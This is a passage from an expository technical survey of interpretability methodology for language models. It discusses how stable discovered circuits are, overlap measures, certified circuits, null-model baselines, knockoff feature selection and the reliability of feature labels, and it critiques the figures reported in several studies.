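The researchers conclude that the task has no single privileged mechanism, but some of their results suggest a common core. The observed overlap is twice what chance would produce, since GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections in this graph and two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. In 20 runs with the overlap penalty, 11 connections appeared in every circuit, though none would be expected to by chance. Those 11 connections alone selected the right name more than 90% of the time.

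The two circuits are also not independent backups. Removing the first from the full model lowered accuracy to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either some of the 96 connections they share are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off.

### Different connections, same behaviour

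*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether differences between circuits affect what they do. In its main task, a model reads a series of random words, later sees the first few again, and has to produce the word that followed them the first time. The researchers varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. They drew three datasets for each of these five conditions and searched for a circuit on each dataset in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

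Circuits used different connections even when they came from the same band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Depending on the model and band, 16 to 46% of the connections found across three draws appeared in only one draw.

These differences had little effect on accuracy when the researchers tested each circuit on other prompts. On prompts from another draw of the same band, circuits were 99.0 to 101.7% as accurate as on their own draw. To test transfer to other bands, the researchers started with the core, the connections common to all five conditions, and measured how much accuracy rose when they added the rest of one band's circuit. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the circuit's own band and 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the gain transferred. Across the five models,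 81 to 97% of the gain transferred.

The test seems to show that whole circuits transfer, which is weaker evidence about their distinctive parts. The researchers describe the added connections as specific to one band, but the gain from adding them equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit. In the researchers' own breakdown, connections found in only one band account for almost none of that gap.

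They call this pattern phantom specialization because the circuits look specialised but do the same job. To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components. The circuits for the two had an overlap of only 0.211, and the gain did not transfer at all. The tests can therefore detect a complete change of mechanism, though a partial one would be harder to detect.

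The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from a donor prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output matched the donor prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when the donor came from the same band. These replacements worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer. The result is therefore better evidence that the bands represent the answer in a common format than that they compute it the same way.

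The circuits in the largest model, however, are not fully interchangeable. Circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and it reversed in four of the five models when they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement.

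### An arbitrary pick or a sample

When several circuits have the same score, the published one may be an arbitrary pick. Another random seed would have produced a different diagram with different labels and the same score. Alternatively, the circuits may be samples from one redundant mechanism, in which case researchers should report the whole class of equivalent circuits and what its members have in common.

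Ties in the score fit both interpretations, so the deciding evidence has to come from other tests.

| Test | Result that favours an arbitrary pick | Result that favours one redundant mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on fresh prompts | The circuits have no more in common than random ones | Some connections or groups recur, and they work by themselves |
| Run the circuits on new kinds of prompt | The circuits disagree with each other | The circuits agree with each other and with the model, including its mistakes |
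| Ablate the common part in the intact model | The model still works | The model fails |
| Ablate the parts that differ | No effect, even together | Little effect separately, a large effect together |

The copying results mostly favour a redundant mechanism. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in the four larger models. Two circuits also matched on which prompts they got right in 78 to 93% of cases. Ablating any one of the 75 circuits reduced the model's accuracy to at most 0.44%, which is evidence against complete backups elsewhere in the network. Whether the model has several independent pathways remains open. The researchers say ablating several circuits together would provide more direct evidence.

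A third possibility is that the model really uses different mechanisms for different prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The circuits formed two groups that matched the sentence templates. They overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups.

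Low overlap alone doesn't prove that circuits use different mechanisms, as the copying experiments showed. But Wu and colleagues describe a case where the difference affected the output. A circuit that promotes plural verbs in one sentence promoted singular verbs when they patched it in another. This is a single example, but it shows why researchers should test circuits on other templates before calling them equivalent.

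How much the ties matter also depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues compare tied circuits to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict a model's answers may accept any circuit that predicts them. The choice matters more to someone who wants to control the model, because a circuit that works on one template may have the opposite effect on another, as in the verb example.

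### Measuring overlap across reruns

The simplest check is to repeat the search on resampled data and report how much the circuits overlap. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. If two runs each select 10 latents and have six in common, there are 14 distinct latents, so the index is 6/14, or 0.43, even though each circuit contains 60% of the other's latents.

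The index is also lower when circuits differ in size. A circuit of five latents contained in a circuit of 10 scores only 0.5. Researchers should therefore report the size of each circuit and the share of it that the other contains. With more than two runs, they should also say whether they averaged the index over pairs of runs or counted the connections found in every run. In the largest Pythia model, the average pairwise index within a band was 0.385, but only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three draws.

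What the check measures depends on which data are resampled. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the six possible pairs of circuits, keeping the templates separate. This measures sampling noise within a template. To find out whether the circuit depends on the wording, a researcher has to resample whole templates (cluster resampling), so that some runs omit a given template. If she resamples individual prompts from a fixed mixture of templates, every run will average over the same mechanisms, and the overlap may be high even if the circuit depends on the wording.

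Some of the instability comes from the scoring method. Integrated gradients multiply an activation's total change by its average slope, which can mislead when the activation changes unevenly between the two inputs. Wu and colleagues instead use conductance, which multiplies the change at each step by the slope at that step and adds up the results. Suppose an activation rises by 3 while its slope is 1, then by 1 while its slope is 0. Conductance gives the true effect, 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, but integrated gradients give 4 × 0.5 = 2. In tests on four models and three tasks, conductance produced circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, and the overlap between runs was generally as high or higher.

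### Treating duplicates as a group

Near-duplicate latents can make two circuits look more different than they are. In the example with 10 latents per run, suppose the four unmatched latents in one circuit are near-copies of the four in the other. The Jaccard index is 0.43 when every latent is counted separately, but 1 when near-copies are counted as one latent. Reporting both figures shows how much of the disagreement arises only because the circuits include different copies.

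A researcher can form the groups before she selects a circuit:

1. Record the latents' activity on varied prompts and group those whose activity is highly correlated.
2. Compare decoder directions as well, because two latents can have the same effect on the network but fire on different words.
3. Run the selection on resampled data and count a group as selected whenever the circuit includes any of its members.
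4. In the intact network, ablate each member separately, then the whole group together.

The joint ablation in the fourth step reveals effects that separate ablations miss because duplicates compensate for each other. If the joint ablation doesn't change the behaviour either, the group may only correlate with it, or a backup outside the group may be compensating.

The prompts used for grouping have to be varied enough to separate latents with different meanings. For example, they need to include irregular plurals to distinguish a latent for plural subjects from one for words ending in "s". The choice of correlation cutoff is also a judgement, so a conclusion that holds at only one cutoff is weak.

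### A vote with a guarantee

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) uses repeated searches to provide a formal guarantee. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs the search on what remains, and repeats the process many times. It certifies a component as in the circuit if the share of runs that select it exceeds a threshold τ, and as out if the share that omit it exceeds τ. Otherwise it leaves the component undecided.

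The guarantee covers any combination of up to r added, deleted or replaced examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The formula follows from how much a few examples can influence the vote. A run misses all r changed examples with probability pʳ, so the changes can shift a component's share of the vote by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above τ therefore keeps at least half of the vote as long as

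τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5

With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, this holds for four changes but not for five. With p = 0.5, it does not hold for even one. Any guarantee requires p above 0.5, so each run must discard more than half of the data on average. With 1,000 prompts and p = 0.9, a typical run uses about 100 prompts, and the guarantee covers changes to four of the 1,000.

The theorem states that a certified decision stays the same after any permitted change. The argument above proves the slightly weaker claim that a component can't switch from in to out. A component with 91% of the vote could still fall below the 90% threshold and become undecided.

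The guarantee also assumes that the search algorithm and its settings stay fixed and that the order of the examples doesn't matter. The guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because the votes come from a finite number of runs. It does not cover a different kind of ablation or a new template that replaces most of the prompts.

Anani and colleagues report that certified circuits in GPT-2 Small had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy. In image classifiers, accuracy on unusual images improved by up to 56%. These figures are the best cases, but they suggest that many components that change from run to run are unnecessary.

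The vote can exclude important latents when they are near duplicates. Suppose that every run selects one of two nearly identical latents, the first in 75% of runs and the second in 25%. Neither reaches the 90% threshold, so the certified circuit omits both, even though every run included one of them. If the researcher counts votes for groups of similar latents instead, the pair gets 100%.

In the copying experiments, the connections common to all five conditions retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Including connections that appeared in at least three of the five recovered nearly all of it.

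### Looking for a smaller circuit

A "minimal" circuit can be either the smallest circuit that works or an irreducible one, which fails if it loses any one member. If a behaviour needs either x alone or y and z together, the circuit {y, z} is irreducible but not the smallest, because {x} also works.

Deleting components one at a time can miss a smaller circuit inside a larger one. In the earlier network that detects a word, the constants g and h cancel each other. If a circuit consists of g, h and the word detector a, zero-ablating any one of the three causes mistakes on a balanced set of prompts, but zero-ablating g and h together leaves a working circuit of one latent, a. A search for smaller circuits should therefore try removing pairs and larger groups, and try several deletion orders.

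*All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched every subset of the 11 connections common to its name-completion circuits and found a circuit of only three connections that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to an attention head in a late layer, and then to the output.

The tiny circuit may work differently from the intact model. It keeps the input that determines what the head passes on, but not the inputs that determine which tokens it attends to, so the head should spread its attention evenly over the prompt. In "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", Tom's name then contributes twice and Anna's once. If the head lowers the scores of the names it attends to, Anna scores higher than Tom because her name appears less often. This explanation is an inference from the diagram, but a researcher could test it by comparing the head's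 attention in the circuit and in the intact model.

The same three connections show why group ablation matters. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Testing them individually would have made all three look dispensable. The size of the joint effect is surprising because the connections form a single chain, so a second cut should add little after the first has broken it, unless the connections also serve other paths. The result needs replication before anyone treats the three as backups for each other.

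The researchers argue that even this core is not essential. When they banned all three connections, the search found no circuit above 80% accuracy on the full task, but it found good circuits when they split the prompts by the order of the names. However, within each half the right name is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by always choosing the name in that position, without checking which name is repeated. To rule this out, they would need to test each circuit on prompts with the other order.

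### Stable artefacts

If a circuit changes with every sample, its exact membership is unreliable, but a circuit that stays the same can still be a proxy. For example, a search based on zero ablation and prompts that contain the word would select the uninformative constant g every time, so g would get 100% of the vote and the strongest guarantee the method offers.

More data from the same source does not help if that source is flawed. The pronoun prompts in the weight-sparse replication allowed a shortcut through the second name, which was exposed only by testing a new kind of prompt. Resampling the original prompts would have preserved the shortcut every time, and a guarantee that the result holds when four prompts change would not have removed it.

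## Comparing the circuit with chance

A search through thousands of latents will find some that fit a behaviour by luck. Resampling the same prompts may not expose them, because the lucky pattern is in the prompts. To judge a score, a researcher needs to compare it with what the same search finds in a null model, a case built to contain no real mechanism.

### The best of 16,384 unrelated latents

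Suppose that a dictionary has 16,384 latents, none of which has anything to do with a behaviour, and that a researcher calculates each latent's correlation with it over 100 prompts. The correlations will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√100, or 0.1. The largest of N such correlations over n prompts is roughly

√(2 ln N / n)

which here is √(2 × 9.70 / 100), or 0.44. The formula runs slightly high. If the activity is bell-shaped noise, the largest correlation is typically about 0.40, and it exceeds 0.44 in about one search in 14. But a single latent chosen in advance would need a correlation of only 0.20 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and about 820 of the 16,384 would reach that by luck.

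More prompts help a lot, while larger dictionaries hurt only moderately. The formula gives 0.14 with 1,000 prompts, and 0.51 with 100 prompts and 425,984 latents.

Groups of latents that match the behaviour by chance score even higher. The ten best of the 16,384 would have correlations averaging about 0.36, so each would explain about 13% of the variance in the behaviour. Because their noise is independent, their average (after flipping the sign of any negative ones) would explain about 60%, but it would explain none of the variance on fresh prompts.

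In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed how selecting variables can make noise look significant. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers and used the first 50 columns to predict the last. The regression as a whole was not significant (p = 0.53). He then kept the 15 columns that were significant at a lenient 25% level and fitted the regression again. It now explained 36% of the variance (p = 0.0005), and six of the 15 columns were significant at the 5% level. The second set of tests was misleading because it did not correct for the earlier selection.

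*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a similar failure in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of regions it tested. The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomized. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in the model's activations had a nominally significant correlation with whether the review was positive.

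A standard correction would probably remove those results. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which would raise the bar for the 16,384 latents to a correlation of about 0.45. But a circuit search also tries groups, thresholds and kinds of ablation, and nobody can easily count those choices. The alternative is to run the entire search on B null cases and compare the results:

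p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 keeps the p-value from ever being zero. With 20 null runs, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048.

### Random circuits and the empty circuit

The easiest null to build is a random circuit of the same size. If the candidate scores no better than random circuits, the search has found nothing special. Scoring better proves much less, because the candidate is the best of many circuits and each random circuit is a single draw. For example, a search that only scores 1,000 random circuits and reports the best will typically return one that outscores about 99.9% of further random circuits.

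One circuit in a network for jet tagging (identifying which particle produced a spray of debris in a collider) ranked at only the 96th percentile of random subsets. The best of 17 random subsets would have an even chance of beating it. A fairer test compares the circuit with the best of N random subsets, where N is the number of candidates the search tried.

Random latents are an especially weak baseline because most are inactive on any given prompt. In Li and Subramani's Gemma-2-2B experiments, only 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 latents changed between a prompt and its altered version. A random group of 226 latents, the size of their average circuit, would include only about 6 to 17 of these. Li and Subramani therefore drew their random controls from latents that received an attribution score on at least one training prompt.

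An empty circuit can be a useful baseline for error counts, because its only errors are the connections it misses. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduce CircuitLasso, which finds connections by running lasso regressions on recorded activity. They tested it on 16 InterpBench transformers with known circuits and counted extra and missing connections as errors. CircuitLasso averaged 2.3 errors, attribution patching with integrated gradients 2.2, and plain attribution patching 3.1. They present this as matching the best existing method with less computation.

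But the known circuits have only 3.3 connections on average. An empty circuit misses all of them, so it averages 3.3 errors, barely more than plain attribution patching does. On two of the 16 networks, all three methods made more errors than an empty circuit would.

### Testing published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned common claims about circuits into statistical tests and applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs. The other four came from published analyses: the name-completion and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 Small, and the induction and docstring circuits in smaller models. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

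Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should each have close to an even chance of outscoring the other. Shi and colleagues allowed a margin of 10 percentage points.
- **Independence:** after the circuit is ablated, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should change the score more than removing a useless one. To get examples of useless connections, they added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

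| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing these tests means only that they found no violation in the data, which is more likely when the dataset is small. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw. The equivalence test also ignores how much the circuit's scores differ from the model's. A circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail, but one that scored far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass.

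Shi and colleagues found substantial failures on minimality. They could remove about half the connections in the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the name-completion circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

They also designed two more flexible tests that use random circuits. The first tests, at the 5% significance level, whether a circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. They drew 100 random circuits, so the candidate had to beat at least 96 of them to pass. Each random circuit consisted of complete paths from input to output, because a random set of connections would often carry no signal.

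All four published circuits passed, even against much larger random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the model's connections, and the other two beat random circuits with 90%. A random circuit with 90% of the connections can still perform poorly because losing a few important ones can be enough to change the output.

The second flexible test compares the damage from ablating a circuit with the damage from ablating random circuits of the same size. Ablating any of the four circuits did more damage than ablating random ones from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, ablating the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage.

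For name completion and Greater-Than, replacing the circuit's signals with values from an altered prompt surprisingly did more damage than replacing every signal in the model. This may be because replacing only the circuit's signals creates a mixture that no prompt would produce, while replacing every signal makes the model respond as it would to the altered prompt. The effect disappeared under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that ablation damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

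They find that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random subnetworks. Because each random circuit was a single draw, the comparison does not show that the published circuits would beat the best random circuit found in an equally long search.

### Shuffling the labels and searching again

A shuffled-label null measures how well the same search can score by chance. The researcher keeps every latent's recorded activity but randomly reassigns the labels (the behaviour on each prompt). This removes any link between activity and behaviour but preserves the correlations between latents. She then repeats the whole search, including any choice of thresholds or group sizes, and records the best score.

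Suppose the best of the 16,384 latents has a correlation of 0.43 with the behaviour. The usual test for a single correlation gives a p-value of about 0.000008. But if none of the latents is related to the behaviour, about 12 of 99 shuffled searches should find a correlation at least that high. The p-value for the search is then (1 + 12)/100, or 0.13, which is no evidence of a relationship.

If the 100 prompts are ten rewordings of each of ten sentences, the researcher should move the labels of all ten rewordings of a sentence together when shuffling, because the data contain closer to ten independent cases than 100. Shuffling the prompts' labels individually would treat them as 100 independent cases and underestimate how well a circuit can score by chance.

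A circuit found by ablation can be compared with chance by searching for a circuit that produces an arbitrary behaviour. The weight-sparse replication did this with its nonsense task of choosing "is" or "when". The search succeeded, so finding a circuit was, by itself, weak evidence of a mechanism. But the nonsense circuit was about three times as large as the one for choosing pronouns, so size did provide some evidence.

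This null removes all association between the latents and the behaviour, so latents with any real association can score above it. The ten correlated but unused latents from the earlier example would pass easily.

### Running the method on a random network

A stronger null comes from applying the whole method to a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing, so any explanation it yields comes from the inputs, the architecture or the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds of method, including circuit discovery, that produce plausible explanations for random networks. It cites Méloux and colleagues, whose exhaustive searches also found many incompatible explanations in random toy networks.

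The paper's own experiments use probes rather than circuits. In the first, the researchers used 1,000 sentences to train probes to distinguish positive from negative film reviews based on BERT's activations. They did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the probes on the random networks.

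In a second experiment, the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only the middle layers of the trained model beat the random networks. The paper warns that the other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing a probe with guessing therefore doesn't separate what the network computed from what was already in the word vectors.

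The third experiment separates the two more clearly. Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the later layers.

| Activations | R² for location |
|---|---|
| Trained word vectors | about 0.45 |
| After random layers | about 0.38 |

The trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, but only slightly better than the word vectors alone. Only the improvement over the word vectors, not the whole R², could support a claim that the model "builds a map".

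*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable latents when they trained SAEs on randomly initialised transformers. These latents may still describe the input correctly. A random network carries information about which word it received, so an SAE can find a latent that fires on a particular word, and a label naming that word would be accurate. But an accurate label doesn't show that the latent belongs to a learned mechanism. Latents that depend on grammar or distant context would be better evidence of learning, because they are less likely to be easy to extract from a random network.

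Faithfulness is hard to measure under this null because a random network usually gives "are" and "is" almost the same probability. The denominator of the faithfulness formula is then close to zero, so the score can take almost any value. Measuring the divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the network's avoids the division, but almost any circuit will match a network whose output barely changes from prompt to prompt.

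Researchers can also use less drastic nulls by randomising a single block, rotating the activations at one layer, or using an early checkpoint from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that each null tests something different. For instance, randomising one block tests whether a result depends on what that block learned. None of these nulls helps a researcher choose between two tied circuits, because both could beat every null.

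### Synthetic copies of latents

The nulls so far test a whole search. Model-X knockoffs provide a null for each latent, in the form of a synthetic copy that behaves like the latent but has no link of its own to the labels. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applied the method to Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. It works as follows:

1. Choose the latents to test. The study took the 512 most active of the 32,768 at layer 3, because the method needs more examples than latents.
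2. Build a synthetic copy of each latent without looking at the labels. Each copy has the same variance as its latent and the same covariances with the other latents. Its covariance with its own latent is lower by an amount s, so that the two can be told apart.
3. Fit one sparse classifier that predicts the labels from all 1,024 inputs, the latents and the copies together.
4. For each latent, calculate W_j, the absolute weight of the latent minus the absolute weight of its copy.
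5. Choose q, the highest acceptable false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected latents that are false positives. Then find the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of W_j at or below −t) / (number of W_j at or above t) ≤ q

and select every latent whose W_j is at least t.

If a latent adds no information about the labels beyond what the other latents provide, the latent and its copy are equally useful to the classifier, so its W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many large positive values are due to chance.

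Suppose q = 0.1, and 25 latents have a W_j of at least 0.2 while two are at or below −0.2. Adding 1 to the two gives a ratio of 3/25, or 0.12, which is above q. If 20 latents reach 0.3 and one is at or below −0.3, the ratio is 2/20, or 0.1, so the method selects those 20. Because of the added 1, the method selects either no latents or at least ten when q = 0.1.

In the study, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 of the 512 latents passed. For the ratio to be at most 0.1, no more than 11 latents can have had a W_j of −0.158 or below. The study concludes that about 25% of these latents carry information about sentiment and 75% do not, but the 75% figure does not follow, because the method limits false positives and does not limit how many informative latents it misses. The study's figures suggest that it missed some. W_j was positive for 332 latents and zero or negative for 180. Uninformative latents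 should produce about as many positive values as negative ones, so chance does not explain roughly 150 of the positive values, which is more than the 129 selected.

The study also reports that the selected latents had an average W_j 5.4 times the average absolute W_j of the rest. Selecting latents by W_j creates part of this gap. Taking the top quarter of normally distributed noise would already give a ratio of 2.

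The guarantee is exact only if the copies match the full joint distribution of the latents, but the study matched only means and covariances, using a Gaussian approximation. SAE latents are usually zero with occasional spikes, and one of the selected latents was active on only 5% of the inputs. A Gaussian copy is nonzero on almost every input, so the 10% rate is approximate.

Near-duplicates make the method much less sensitive. If two latents are identical, neither adds anything once the classifier has the other, so both count as uninformative even if they carry the whole signal. The way the study built its copies spreads this problem to the other latents, because it used the same s for all of them and capped s at twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. That eigenvalue approaches zero when any two latents are nearly identical. Suppose every latent has a variance of 1 and one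 pair has a correlation of 0.98. The smallest eigenvalue is then at most 0.02, so s is at most 0.04. All 512 copies would have a correlation of at least 0.96 with their originals, and the classifier would struggle to tell any latent from its copy. Testing groups of similar latents together would reduce the problem.

Finally, the word "real" in the study's title overstates what knockoffs can show, which is only that a latent adds predictive information. In the earlier example, the suppressor z and the ten unused latents all help predict s when combined with the others, so all 11 would count as true discoveries. The study acknowledges that association does not imply causal importance. Its labels also describe the reviews, not Pythia-70M's response to them, so a latent can be correctly selected because it carries information about sentiment, even if the model does not use that information.

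### Prompts the search has not seen

The simplest way to guard against lucky findings is to score the circuit on prompts that weren't used to find it. Yin and colleagues report a large gap between scores on the prompts used in the search and scores on new ones. In one experiment, CircuitLasso used 32,768 latents from the last layer of GPT-2 Small to predict whether linguists had judged a sentence acceptable. There were 8,551 training sentences, or almost four latents for each sentence. The table shows the results as the lasso penalty increases from zero to a setting that left almost no weight on any latent.

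| Penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.36% | 71.10% |
| Small | 95.70% | 72.77% |
| Larger | 85.44% | 72.48% |
| Almost all weight removed | 70.44% | 69.14% |

A sparse circuit can overfit badly. Without a penalty, the training accuracy suggests a nearly complete account of acceptability, but almost 29% of the test predictions are wrong. The small penalty gives the best test accuracy but still leaves a gap of 23 percentage points.

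The last row is a baseline, because a classifier with almost no weights can do little except give the more common answer. It still scores 69.14%, and the best circuit improves on that by only 3.6 points. Even this gain may be slightly overstated, because Yin and colleagues chose the penalty that did best on the test set. Ideally, researchers would use one part of the prompts to search, a second to choose the settings, and a third only once, for the final score.

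Their faithfulness scores for these circuits came from the training sentences, so the scores could not reveal this overfitting. One circuit also contained a connection from a latent for hunger and thirst to a latent for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call it spurious and suggest that the two often appear together in the data, as in the example sentence "He said that himself was hungry." New sentences from the same collection would probably contain the same coincidence, just as resampling would have preserved the shortcut in the pronoun prompts.

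### Circuits for other tasks

A circuit may beat random circuits and hold up on new prompts because it contains components that the network needs for almost everything. Ablating it would then damage the behaviour, but a label such as "the addition circuit" would be misleading. Li and Subramani tested for this by using circuits from other tasks as the comparison. For each task, they calculated

specificity gap = accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost when ablating the other tasks' circuits

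They used six tasks: addition, logical expressions, name completion, questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They searched for circuits on 1,000 examples of each task and measured accuracy on 200 others, in five models with two to four billion parameters.

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks passed the comparison with random components. When Li and Subramani selected circuits by integrated gradients, ablating a circuit removed on average 56% more of the model's original accuracy than ablating a random set with the same number of each type of component. But ablating another task's circuit did almost exactly as much damage, with an average difference (the specificity gap) of only 0.7 percentage points.

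The circuits overlapped heavily, which explains most of this. For circuits selected by integrated gradients, the average Jaccard index between two different tasks was 0.56. For the same task, circuits found by integrated gradients and by a second gradient-based method had an index of 0.23, so in this case the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task.

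Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific, with an average gap of 29.4 points. In an appendix, Li and Subramani repeated the test with SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B, but measured each loss as a percentage of the model's original accuracy on the task.

| Unit, Gemma-2-2B | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 28.3% |

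Ablating the latents for addition removed all of the model's accuracy on addition. For the colour questions and the two sets of exam questions, ablating a task's own latents removed 55 to 72%. Ablating another task's latents removed 26 to 31% on these four tasks, so a substantial part of the damage was not specific to the task. Some of it may come from ablating latents that handle multiple-choice questions, a format three of the tasks share.

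The other two tasks had no gap. The model's accuracy on logical expressions was about 51%, close to guessing between true and false, so ablation could hardly lower it. For name completion, ablating the 256 shared latents had no effect on accuracy.

The gap does not adjust for circuit size, so a task with an unusually large circuit could appear more specific than it is. The latent results come from only one model. Latent circuits also varied a great deal within each task. On average, the task's circuit covered only 17% of an individual example's circuit.

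A low gap counts against the claim that a circuit explains how the network does one particular task, but the circuit may still support other claims. Li and Subramani point out that networks may reuse general-purpose parts across many tasks, in which case the shared components are a real mechanism worth studying. To support the claim about one task, a researcher should compare the circuit with circuits for closely related tasks, such as an addition circuit with a subtraction circuit, because beating a circuit for an unrelated task is much easier.

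## Testing whether features mean what their labels say

None of the scores discussed so far uses the labels, so a circuit could beat every null model even if all its labels were wrong. To test a label, a researcher has to derive predictions from it that could turn out false. From the label "plural subject", for example, she can predict which text the latent should fire on and how the model's output should change when she alters the latent.

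### Predicting where a latent fires

The usual automatic test uses two language models. The first reads passages on which the latent was active and writes a label. The second sees only the label and some new passages, and predicts on which of them the latent fires. The score is the share of correct predictions. (An earlier version, by Bills and colleagues in 2023, had the second model guess how active the unit was at each token, and scored the correlation between the guesses and the real values.)

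Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran such a test five times on a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The scores averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so the average over many latents is repeatable.

How hard the test is depends on which passages are chosen where the latent doesn't fire. Suppose a latent fires only on words for dogs but is labeled "animals". A researcher tests the label on 50 passages where the latent fires and 50 random ones where it doesn't, two of which mention other animals. The label is wrong only on those two, so it scores 98%. If she replaces the 50 random passages with passages about cats and horses, the label predicts firing on all 100 and scores 50%.

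Labels can also be wrong because they usually come from the passages with the strongest activations. Bolukbasi, Pearce and Yuan (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a neuron in BERT's final layer that seemed to respond to song titles on one dataset, but its top sentences on another dataset had nothing to do with song titles. One of the datasets had 58,645 sentences, so the ten strongest examples would be less than 0.02% of it. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish directions that track a concept within one dataset from directions that track it globally.

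They studied BERT before SAEs became common, but researchers label latents in much the same way. A partial remedy is to sample firings from the whole range of activation strengths. If a label fits all of the strongest tenth of a latent's firings but only 30% of the rest, it fits 37% overall.

Even an accurate label doesn't show that the model uses the latent. Chanin cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which baselines with random features did as well as trained SAEs on automatic labelling. Similarly, SAEs trained on random networks can have latents that people find interpretable.

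### What human ratings measure

Marks and colleagues showed raters the tokens and passages that activated each unit, and the output tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers ablated it. The raters described each unit and rated it from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings. For the two tasks, the researchers chose the 30 units with the largest estimated effects.

| Units chosen | Neurons | Latents |
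|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| For verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| For the profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The profession latents have the highest ratings, although the researchers judged 55 of the 67 latents in the profession circuit irrelevant to profession. If the 30 rated latents all came from that circuit, at least 18 were among those 55. Many of the circuit's latents detect gendered pronouns or names, which makes them easy to describe. So the individual latents can be highly interpretable even when a label such as "recognises the profession" is wrong for the group.

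Marks and colleagues also noticed that raters often described the topic of the passages, such as politics, and missed grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. Most latents in the agreement circuit have grammatical roles, so this may explain part of the gap between 62.3 and 81.5. The raters were machine learning researchers from a Slack channel for people interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues expect that ratings from a random sample of people would vary more.

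### Latents that stay silent

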